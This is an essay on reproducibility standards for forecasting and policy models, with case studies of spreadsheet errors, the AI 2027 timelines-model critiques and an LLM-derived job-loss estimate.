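A higher level is not always better, since a package at level 8 may fail to reproduce the published numbers while one at level 5 succeeds. Brodeur and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data and moved 43 tables and figures from levels 6 and 7 down to level 5 because the cleaned data had produced the right results. The summary grid in their paper also defines levels 6 to 8 slightly differently from the written descriptions used here. A checker would do better to report the package's contents and the outcome of the rerun separately.

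Checkers score each table or figure, and the highest and lowest scores within one paper differ by 2.9 levels on average, partly because different people choose different tables. For a forecast, it would be clearer to grade the headline date and say so.

### Rules written for policy reports

Journals designed their rules for research on what has already happened, whereas *A Framework for Open Policy Analysis* (Hoces de la Guardia, Grant and Miguel, 2021) sets out rules for reports on what a future policy would do. Like AI strategy models, these reports combine data and published research with guesswork.

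The framework has three principles. Open materials means roughly what a replication package means in economics. Open analysis means that a reader can follow the method from a short summary down to the code, and that the analyst labels every input as data, research or guesswork. Each input from research is listed with its source page and table, and each guess is listed with the analyst's name and the date. Open output means that the analyst chooses one main result, fixes its format before seeing the numbers if possible, and shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In the training example, the funder would have to decide in advance which of the three average costs to report.

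A dispute over a proposed US wealth tax shows why the inputs matter. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that it would raise $187 billion, while Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers put the figure at $25–75 billion. The $75 billion comes from estimating the total wealth of the wealthy, as estate-tax receipts divided by their death rate and by the effective estate-tax rate, and then taxing it at 2%. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that the same method gives $167 billion with the death rate at age 60 instead of 70 and an effective tax rate of 13% instead of 13.5%. Changing the tax rate alone would raise the estimate only to about $78 billion, so nearly all of the increase comes from the choice of age. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues are not neutral, because they used Saez and Zucman's estimate as their model of open analysis, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

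*An Open Policy Analysis for Deworming Interventions* (Hoces de la Guardia, 2021) describes how open policy analysis was applied in full to a cost-benefit model of treating schoolchildren for parasitic worms. The team wrote down each step in words, turned it into an equation and then into code, and kept all three in one document. A web page used the same code, so a change in the document also changed the page. The work took 1.5 to 2.4 person-years, which is far too much for most grant decisions.

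Hoces de la Guardia also warns that publishing code is not enough. Advocates and opponents of a policy could each publish a working model with an interactive page while hiding in the code the choices that favour their side, and both packages would still reproduce their results when rerun.

The *Guidelines for Open Policy Analysis*, from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), break the framework into nine steps for analysts who cannot do everything. Analysts can take each step separately, at any of three levels of rigour, with ordinary practice as level 0. They declare their own compliance in a sentence in the report and a message to BITSS.

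England's National Health Service has its own levels for analytical work. According to Python Health Data Science's *Levels of RAP*, even the lowest requires code in an open-source language and a review of that code by a colleague. A spreadsheet would not meet the language requirement, but the review is a useful addition to the journals' rules, since a data editor's staff do not look for coding errors.

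### Adapting the rules to spreadsheets and simulations

No standard in economics was made for a spreadsheet full of guesses, but most of the rules have a close equivalent.

| Item | What the modeller supplies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A table with each input's name, unit, value or range, and source | Availability statement, variable descriptions, citations |
| Source files | The data behind the inputs and the steps that turn them into ranges | Raw data, cleaning code |
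| Model | Code, or a spreadsheet with a text list of its formulas | Analysis code in a usable format |
| Randomness | Seed, number of draws, saved draws | README section on randomness |
| Instructions | Software versions, running time, steps, and the source of each published figure | README |
| Terms of use | A licence that allows reruns and changes | Licence |
| Archive copy | A dated, fixed copy for every published figure | Trusted archive |
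| Change log | What changed, when, and the effect on the results | The Association's policy on revisions |

If the model is a spreadsheet, the replication package needs a text list of each cell's address, formula and value. A spreadsheet normally displays the results of its formulas rather than the formulas themselves, and exporting a sheet as comma-separated text (CSV) saves only the values. With the list, a checker can read the calculation without the original program and compare two versions line by line.

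No one should type a number over a formula. Suppose the funder's spreadsheet computes research-years from *s* and *y*, and an analyst replaces that formula with its current value, 80. The sheet still returns the published $25,000 per research-year, so it passes a rerun. But if a critic lowers the share who stay from 0.5 to 0.3, the answer remains $25,000 when it should rise to $41,700. The list of formulas would expose the mistake, and so would changing each input in turn to see whether the result moves.

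The table of inputs also needs a line on how the inputs depend on each other. The training example assumes that *s* and *y* are independent, but they could rise and fall together if a good job market keeps more graduates in the field and keeps them there longer. If they did so perfectly, the mean cost would be about $36,000 instead of $31,700, even with the same ranges.

Random numbers need more care than other inputs. Excel's RAND function takes no seed and generates new numbers whenever the sheet recalculates. A modeller who uses it should paste the numbers into a separate sheet as fixed values, or move the simulation into code with a fixed seed.

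A seed does not guarantee the same result on every machine. Software updates can affect results, as the change in R did for one of the audited papers. The operating system and hardware can also affect them, according to the Psych Transparency Guide's *Analytic Reproducibility*. Saving the random draws protects against a change in the random-number generator, because anyone can feed the old draws into new software.

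### How close a rerun must come

With the same draws and the same software, a rerun should match exactly. With new draws it will not, and the package should state how large a difference to expect. For a mean, the usual measure is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation of the draws / √(number of draws).

In the training example, the standard deviation is about $17,200, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of about $172. A rerun with a different seed has a random error of the same size, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of √2 × $172, or about $243. About 95% of correct reruns should therefore fall within about $480 (1.96 × $243) of the published mean. A larger gap is a reason to look for a mistake, but it does not prove there is one, since about one correct rerun in twenty will differ by more than that by chance.

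Halving the error takes four times as many draws, so the tolerance narrows slowly. The funder would need about 450,000 draws to bring the mean within $50 of its long-run value in 95% of runs. A funder that runs 10,000 draws and reports $31,729 is giving more digits than the simulation can support.

This formula applies only to means. Forecasts of AI progress usually report a median and a range, and the error of a percentile depends on how many draws fall near it. The 95th percentile in the training example is about $66,900, and its standard error is about $750, more than four times that of the mean, because few draws fall that high. Instead of calculating this error, modellers can run the model 20 times with different seeds and publish the spread of the results.

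The formula would also fail completely if the range for *s* began at 0 instead of 0.2, because some simulated programmes would retain almost nobody and the true mean cost per research-year would be infinite. Each run would still print a finite mean, but the means would not converge as the number of draws increased. The modeller should then report the median or change the range.

### The training programme's package

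The funder's package can be small. The layout below follows the data editor's advice and resembles that of *Code and Data for: Report for 2024 by the AEA Data Editor* (Vilhuber and Sachdev, 2025).

```
README.pdf                    instructions and map of results
LICENSE.txt                   terms of use
CHANGES.txt                   change log
inputs.csv                    table of inputs
data/raw/graduate_survey.csv  answers from earlier graduates
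code/main.py                  runs the two programs below
code/01_ranges.py             survey answers to ranges
code/02_cost.py               ranges to costs
results/draws.csv             10,000 draws of s and y
results/summary.csv           published figures
```

The table of inputs has five lines.

| Input | Unit | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme cost | US dollars | 2,000,000 | Approved budget |
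| Trainees | People | 40 | Programme plan |
| Share who stay, *s* | Fraction | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 | Survey, through `01_ranges.py` |
| Years each one stays, *y* | Years | Uniform, 2 to 6 | Survey, through `01_ranges.py` |
| Link between *s* and *y* | None | Independent | Judgement of a named analyst, with date |

The programs read these values from the file, so nobody can change the table and forget to change the code. The README gives the seed, the exact versions of Python and its packages, and the instruction to run `main.py`, which takes a few seconds. It also defines the headline figure as the mean of the simulated ratios and lists the tolerances for a rerun with another seed.

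| Result | Approximate value | Tolerance with 10,000 new draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of a research-year | $31,700 | $480 |
| Median cost | $27,200 | $510 |
| 95th percentile | $66,900 | $2,100 |
| Chance that the cost exceeds the $40,000 ceiling | 24% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Cost divided by expected research-years | $25,000 | None: must match exactly |

With the survey file and `01_ranges.py`, this package could reach level 10 on the economists' scale. Without them it would stop at level 5.

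Over a year, the change log might read:

- **Version 1.0, 2 March:** First publication. Mean cost $31,700.
- **Version 1.1, 9 April:** Clearer instructions in the README. All results are the same.
- **Version 2.0, 15 September:** Range for *s* now 0.2 to 0.6, after a new survey. Mean cost rises to $37,700.

### Web models that change after publication

The owner of an interactive web model can improve the code or update a default at any time. A figure that someone quoted the week before then disappears from the page, and regenerating it requires both the old code and the old inputs, as it did after AI Futures Project's change of August 2026. A link that stores the user's settings is not enough, because it opens those settings in the new model.

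The American Economic Association's *Policy on Revisions of Data and Code Deposits* prohibits authors from replacing a published deposit. A correction becomes version 2, version 1 stays available unless it breaches privacy or copyright, and each version links to the other. The author must list every change. The article's link moves to the new version only if the changes could not affect any table or figure. Otherwise, it stays with the old version so that readers find the files that produced the published results.

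The owner of a web model could follow the same rules with little extra work. The page would show a version number next to every result and let users download their settings in a file. Whenever the owner published a forecast, or changed a default that affects one, they would archive the code and default inputs under a new version number. Each forecast would stay linked to the version that produced it. Old versions would not have to stay interactive, as long as readers could download and run them. People who quote a result would then include its version and settings.

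The Association's data editor reviews every revised deposit but reruns the code only in select cases, so later versions have usually been checked less thoroughly than the original. This weakness would be worse for a web model. Few authors revise a package after publication, but AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in both August and November 2026, and a check of the December 2025 version would not show that the later ones run correctly.

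## Whether the calculation matches its description

A replication package can reproduce every published number even if its program calculates something other than what the authors describe. Finding such a mismatch requires comparing the calculation with the description.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, an information systems researcher at the University of Hawaii, combined audits of 113 spreadsheets in real use. The auditors found errors in 88% of them. Some audits counted only errors large enough to matter, so the share with at least one wrong cell is probably higher. People who read a spreadsheet carefully still miss many errors. In an experiment published in 1999, Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked students to look for them. Students working alone found 63%, and groups of three found 83%.

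The best-known spreadsheet error in economics is in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War, and politicians cited the paper when arguing for budget cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the result from public data. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their spreadsheet, where he found a formula that averaged only 15 of the 20 countries.

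Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin (2013) calculated the correct average as 2.2% growth. The faulty formula explains only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two figures. Most of the rest came from data that Reinhart and Rogoff left out for some years, and from a way of averaging that gave one very bad year in New Zealand as much weight as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake in the formula but defended their averaging.

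*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a reference work for health funders, put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 for each year of healthy life saved. That figure made deworming look like one of the most cost-effective programmes in global health and influenced which charities donors favoured. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the underlying spreadsheet, traced its formulas and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43, almost 100 times the published figure.

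Rerunning either spreadsheet would have returned the published figure. Each error was found only when an outsider had the file and read the formulas.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

AI Futures Project released the code for its AI 2027 forecast in April 2025, so outsiders could compare the code with the written description. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

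The simpler of their two models extends the trend in time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time in METR's tests. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Both assumed that the horizon was currently doubling every 4.5 months.

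Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether later doublings would take equally long. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the one before. Jurkovic's probabilities, in the same order, were 50%, 40% and 10%.

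In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, ending in January 2029 if the count begins in April 2025. Neither the starting horizon nor the target affects this limit. The table gives the time to reach each forecaster's target from the real starting horizon and from an absurdly short one, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no AI help with research.

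| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Months if doubling time is constant | Months if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 46 | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years (Lifland) | 52 | 234 | 44.8 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet the superexponential curve reaches it less than eight months later. On the same curve, even a system that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work would become a superhuman coder within four years.

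Peter Johnson, who posted his findings in an online discussion, told Lifland that the model hardly responded to what current AI can do. The most thorough audit is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist. titotal derived the equation for the curve because the write-up contained almost no equations. titotal also reports that a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

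The write-up says that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the program does that, so this behaviour is not a bug. But few readers would work out from that sentence that almost half of the simulations have a built-in deadline. Johnson argued that an assumption with so much influence on the result belonged at the front of the forecast, and Lifland agreed that it deserved more prominence.

The forecasters have a good answer to the nanosecond test. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the doubling at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months and each earlier one took longer by the same rule, the first would take about 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity after about 160 years. But the published program did not make this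 adjustment, so anyone who changed only the starting horizon got a misleading answer.

### What else the critics found

The program also has to estimate how much AI speeds up research at each point on the way to a superhuman coder. With typical inputs, research runs at 1.1 times its unaided speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. For the points in between, the code used

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ᵖ,

where *p* is the share of the distance covered. Lifland had meant to apply this kind of growth only to the extra speed that AI provides, which is the part above 1:

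1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ᵖ.

| Share of the distance covered | Speed-up in the code | Speed-up intended |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (before the start) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas agree at the start and end, so testing only those points would not have revealed the error. In between, the code overstated AI's contribution, and the forecast dates came out too early.

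titotal discovered the problem with a backcast. Run backwards to 2022, the calculation gave a speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024. From this mismatch, titotal concluded that the forecasters had chosen a bad equation. They replied that the equation was a coding mistake, and pointed out that their original program stored each speed-up as the amount above 1, which makes sense only with the intended formula. The write-up could not settle the question because it was too vague. The forecasters also conceded that they would have caught the bug if they had run a backcast before publishing.

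Their second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR compares AI systems with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores and predicted that AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, in 2026. But titotal searched the simulation code and found that, instead of this curve, it used date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

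The critic, titotal, also made a mistake here. In the first version of the critique, titotal called the write-up false for not disclosing these ranges, but they were in a table in the section on RE-Bench. titotal published a correction and an apology, but maintained that most readers would think the curve had produced the dates. The forecasters agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the ranges drew on the curve but did not come from it alone. In their defence, the original text did give a reason for departing from the curve, and the two forecasters could not have had different ranges if the program had taken its dates from a single curve.

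The fault was plainer in the publicised graph, because its curve did not come from the model, as Lifland confirmed to titotal. The AI 2027 website showed this curve of rising time horizons next to the results for real AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project and the writer Scott Alexander, who had helped to write the scenario, shared versions of the graph online and treated new results near the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

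The curve did not match its caption. Well after the critique appeared, the forecasters found that their code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon instead of the horizon itself. They apologised for the graph but disputed that it had worked in their favour. The graph's curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked even better beside the model's actual output.

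titotal also suspected that the program took its starting date from the computer's clock, in which case the same files might give different answers on different days. Another complaint was that one step of the second model assumed a doubling time of three months, although by that stage the superexponential version would have cut it to less than half that. The forecasters said that this might be true.

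One argument for superexponential growth counted against it. The write-up noted that companies used to wait about seven months before releasing a trained model and now waited about one. A shrinking wait makes progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it was, so the recent speed-up may be partly an illusion. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

### The forecasters' reply

AI Futures Project, which had offered bounties for useful criticism, paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Together, the fixes and improvements, including a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

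Correcting the interpolation accounts for nine months of this 27-month shift. Nine months is a long time in a forecast whose original median was little more than two years away. The other 18 months include the effects of design changes. In an update dated May 2025, for example, Lifland replaced the fixed 10% with a range and let the acceleration begin later in some simulations.

The forecasters rejected most of the critique, especially titotal's conclusion that nobody should base decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theoretical basis and a good match with past data, as this one did. They replied that people can't avoid assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive. For example, someone who starts law school because AI seems too speculative to consider is in effect betting that it is far off. The forecasters argued that the evidence will never be as solid as in physics, so the alternative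 to a flawed model is unaided intuition. They think a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, just as armies learn from war games even though no game predicts a war exactly.

They added that they did not trust the model completely themselves and had never asked anyone else to. In Lifland and Jurkovic's original results, Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030 because he thought the factors missing from the models would mostly cause delay. The group also argued that publishing a model lets other people correct it.

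Johnson and titotal could find these faults because the group had published its code, whereas nobody can run a backcast on a hunch. The argument that a flawed model beats intuition is less convincing when the flaw is a bug. A rough guess at a doubling time still reflects the forecaster's judgement, but the faulty interpolation made AI's contribution larger than Lifland himself believed. A model can also do worse than intuition if its graphs and code lead readers to trust it too much, which was one of titotal's main complaints. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer to the write-up that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

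Lifland and his colleagues now think they gave superexponential growth too little weight. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about AI 2027, Lifland explains that an AI better than the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so the doublings must speed up at some point. He also argues that planning and noticing mistakes are useful in all long tasks, so going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. In the group's newer model, he gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%.

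Even if the first argument is right, it does not establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. titotal doubts the second argument as well, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results to show how little the data could settle. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The dispute continued after the bugs were fixed, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues still listed disagreement about superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

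Lifland told AXRP in the same interview that he accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms but almost none of the case against this kind of modelling. Lifland and colleagues report that by November 2026 all the group's forecasters thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Even if they are right, the interpolation in the 2025 program was still wrong. Their new forecast relies mainly on evidence that did not exist in 2025.

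### Three kinds of problem

The critique mixes three kinds of problem that need different remedies. The first is a coding error, where the program does something its author did not intend, as with the interpolation. The second is a misdescription, where the program may work as intended but the text or a graph misrepresents it, as with the RE-Bench curve. The third is a disagreement about an assumption, where a critic may think the modeller chose badly even if the program matches the text.

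Disagreements about assumptions can matter more than bugs, and fixing the code doesn't resolve them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates to the AI 2027 forecast. In *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz gives the company's median for a superhuman coder as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. One difference is how long they expect AI to take to learn to work without ready-made tests of its code. Jurkovic estimates about three months, Lifland about six, and FutureSearch 18.

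Critics cannot always tell whether they have found a poor assumption or a coding error. titotal took the interpolation for a poor assumption, and it came to be seen as a coding error only after Lifland explained what he had intended. Modellers could avoid this confusion by publishing each formula in words and symbols before anyone questions it. Without that record, they could later present an embarrassing assumption as an error, or an error as a deliberate choice.

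### What each check would catch

| Problem | Kind | Rerun | Code reading | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date taken from the clock | Coding | Yes, if run on another day | Yes | Perhaps |
| Five countries missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's average | Coding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong interpolation of research speed-ups | Coding | No | Only if the reader knows the intended formula | Yes, if the description gives the formula |
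| RE-Bench curve not used in the simulation | Description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Graph not produced by the model | Description | Yes, if the checker looks for the source of each figure | Yes | Yes |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Assumption | No | No | No |

Rerunning the code is the weakest of these checks, but checkers following the routine that economics journals use would have flagged the graph. The American Economic Association's checkers look for the line of code that produces each figure, and the model's code had none for this one. They might also have questioned the RE-Bench curve, but its graph could have passed if the package contained separate code for drawing it.

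Reading the code is a good way to find out whether a calculation feeds into the result. The original program had only about 300 lines, so a patient outsider could follow all of it. But a reader has no reason to object to 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ᵖ, which is an ordinary way to draw a smooth curve between two values. Reading code is also tiring, and Panko's students missed more than a third of the planted errors when they worked alone on a much simpler task.

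To rebuild a model independently, the checker has to turn every sentence of its description into a calculation. Anyone rebuilding the AI 2027 model would soon have noticed that the write-up gave the speed-up at the start and at the end but no clear formula for the points between. If they had chosen the intended formula, their median would have been about nine months later than the published one. If they had chosen the formula the code used by mistake, the results would have matched and the bug would have gone unnoticed. The checker should therefore list every gap in the description and how they filled it, even when the two results agree.

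When the results differ, the rebuild does not show which result is wrong. In the training example, a checker who gets $25,000 instead of $31,700 may have found a bug, an unclear sentence or their own misunderstanding. The checker can find out by comparing intermediate values, such as the research-years in the first ten simulations, to see where the two calculations first differ. This requires the original code, but the checker should preferably see it only after finishing the rebuild, because someone who has seen a mistake can easily copy it.

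Rebuilding a model cannot test an assumption or input that both versions share. A second program with the same 10% rule would also reach infinity after 45 months. It would start from the same 15 minutes and carry over any fault in METR's data. METR has had to make a statistical correction to its time-horizon estimates.

Much of what Johnson and titotal found came from tests that took less work than a complete rebuild. They gave the model an absurd input, ran it backwards, and worked out by hand what the curve does in the long run. The forecasters could have run these tests themselves in an afternoon. Such tests work best when someone writes down beforehand what a sensible answer would look like. For example, a speed-up of 0.6 in 2022 is obviously wrong only to someone who already knows the figure should not fall below 1.

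Checkers can also make mistakes in their own code. titotal had run the backcast with Jurkovic's inputs. When the forecasters repeated it with Lifland's, their exponential curve looked substantially better than titotal's. They found that the two sets of inputs give similar curves, so they suspected a problem in titotal's version. titotal, too, had published the code, so anyone can look for the cause.

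## Inputs that come from judgement or from a language model

An independent rebuild uses the same inputs as the original, so it can't show whether those inputs are any good. In AI strategy models, many inputs are judgements, and some now come from a language model.

When an economist reports that a course raised wages by 4%, a checker can run the same regression on the same data and get 4% again. A judgement can't be rerun in this way. Suppose the funder in the training example has no survey of earlier graduates, and an analyst guesses that half of the researchers will stay in the field. If a checker asks her again next month, she may repeat her first answer from memory or change it because of something she has learned since. If the checker asks a colleague instead, he will give his own judgement, and if he says 30%, neither of them has necessarily made a mistake.

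A checker can still ask who gave the number, what they know about the subject, and when they gave it, since a guess about AI from 2023 may be badly out of date. The checker needs the exact question too, because "what share will stay in the field?" could refer to the first year after the programme or the fourth, and could include or exclude people who go on to a doctorate. The analyst should also give a range, say how likely the true value is to fall inside it, and write down her reasons.

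It also matters whether the analyst had seen the model's output before she guessed the share. The funder will pay up to $40,000 for a research-year. If the researchers who stay do so for four years, a share of 0.30 gives a cost of $41,700 per research-year and a share of 0.35 gives $35,700. An analyst who knows this can bring the grant under the limit by raising her guess five percentage points, perhaps without realising that the result influenced her. Changing an input after seeing the result is sometimes reasonable, since an absurd result is evidence that an input is wrong, but the record should keep both values and the reason for the change.

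In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, recommended a similar habit for all analytical writing. He advised writers to state how confident they are in each important claim and what kind of support it has, distinguishing a study they examined carefully from one they skimmed, and an expert's opinion from a vague impression. In the funder's table of inputs, "judgement of a named analyst" might become "my impression from talking to about ten graduates". A reader would then know that a survey of 100 graduates should replace it.

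### Asking several people

One analyst's guess may not be enough for an input that matters a lot. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe a group method in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018). IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

1. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the first two. Experts also write down their reasons.
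2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. They do not have to agree.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The analyst averages the second estimates.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst first has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose one expert's best guess for the share who stay is 0.5, and the expert is 60% confident that the share is between 0.3 and 0.7. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives 0.2 to 0.8.

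The funder used the same endpoints, but its program never draws a value outside them, whereas the expert sees a 10% chance that the true share lies outside them. A uniform distribution with 5% of its probability below 0.2 and 5% above 0.8 runs from about 0.17 to 0.83. Using it would raise the mean cost of a research-year from $31,700 to about $33,200, an increase of about three times the $480 tolerance for a rerun. If a table of inputs lists only "0.2 to 0.8", the reader cannot tell which distribution is meant.

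The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The analyst measures the gap between these expected shares, *p*, and the observed shares, *s*:

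*D* = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*).

With *N* questions, 2*ND* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst uses this distribution to calculate the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals, so 2*ND* is about 0.9 and the score is 0.83. The second gives ranges that are too narrow, and the true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so 2*ND* is about 15 and the score is 0.002. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges before the final weighting, but that rarely makes up for a gap of more than 400 to 1.

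Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI forecasts. Somebody who can predict next quarter's benchmark scores may have no special insight into 2035, and a score on ten questions can depend a lot on luck. Averaging can also hide the most useful information. Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80, and a number in between would have represented neither view. They ran the model separately with each person's inputs, which takes less work than a formal protocol and lets readers see how much the disagreement matters.

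### Nearly 100 million jobs

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the US Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. The staff explain in the report that they got the key input by asking a language model.

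The staff started from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, which lists 15,638 detailed tasks for 774 of them. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate how far technology could automate each task in the next ten years: not at all, with a human in the loop, partially or fully. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and turned the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

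| Step | What the staff's account of the method provides | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Source and number of tasks | Yes |
| Model | "GPT-4.1", with no settings | Roughly, while OpenAI offers it |
| Prompt | A paraphrase | No |
| Number of runs | Nothing | No |
| The 15,638 ratings | Nothing | No |
| Weight of core tasks | Double | Yes |
| Points for each rating | Nothing | No |
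| Conversion of scores into jobs lost | Nothing | No |
| Employment | Source and year | Yes |

The missing points matter even if everyone accepts the ratings. An occupation might have two core tasks, one rated "fully" and one "human in the loop", and two supplemental tasks, one rated "partially" and one "not at all". If the four ratings are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the order the staff list them, the occupation scores 56%. If only full automation counts, it scores 33%. For an occupation with a million workers, that is a difference of more than 220,000 jobs if the score is also the share of workers displaced. That assumption is doubtful, because an employer may keep a worker whose tasks are half automated and give them other work.

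The staff printed results for the 20 occupations with the largest losses. These add up to 32.3 million jobs, so two thirds of the total comes from occupations that readers can't see. The printed results also contain a probable mistake. Dividing the jobs lost by the percentage lost gives about 3.9 million home health aides and, separately, about 3.9 million personal care aides. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one figure for the two occupations combined, which was just under 4 million in 2023. The staff seem to have used the combined figure twice, which would make their total 1.0 to 1.6 million too high. That is a small part of the total, but the same mistake may affect other occupations, and nobody can check without the full table.

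Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the number of times the staff ran theirs could affect the results. The effect on the national total is probably small. If each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied at random by about 0.2 between runs, the average of 15,638 ratings would vary by only about 0.002, or somewhat more if large occupations get more weight. The effect is larger for a single occupation, where scores based on about 20 tasks would vary by four or five percentage points. The staff's figure of 89% for fast food workers might therefore come out as 84% or 94%.

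The wording of the prompt is a bigger worry, because it can push all the ratings in the same direction. A change in wording that raised every rating by 0.05 would add about 8 million jobs in a workforce of 160 million, and repeating the original prompt would never reveal the shift. The modeller has to try several wordings and publish the spread of results.

The most useful thing the Senate staff could release is the file of ratings. Anyone could then recompute the total without a language model, even after OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1. The ratings would still be judgements, which only other raters could check. The staff say they built on *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Eloundou and colleagues, who collected ratings from both people and a model, so they could compare the two. Eloundou's team asked only whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality.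 The Senate staff asked what almost any technology could do within ten years, which is a forecast that nobody can check yet.

The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and acknowledged ChatGPT's limitations. But they labelled their tables "ChatGPT's prediction", which is misleading because the staff chose the rule that converted ChatGPT's task ratings into predicted job losses.

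### £45 billion a year

More has been published about the British estimate. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *State of digital government review*, published on 21 January 2025, put the benefits of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year. According to The Stack, the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, later told MPs that the review contained no breakdown of the figure.

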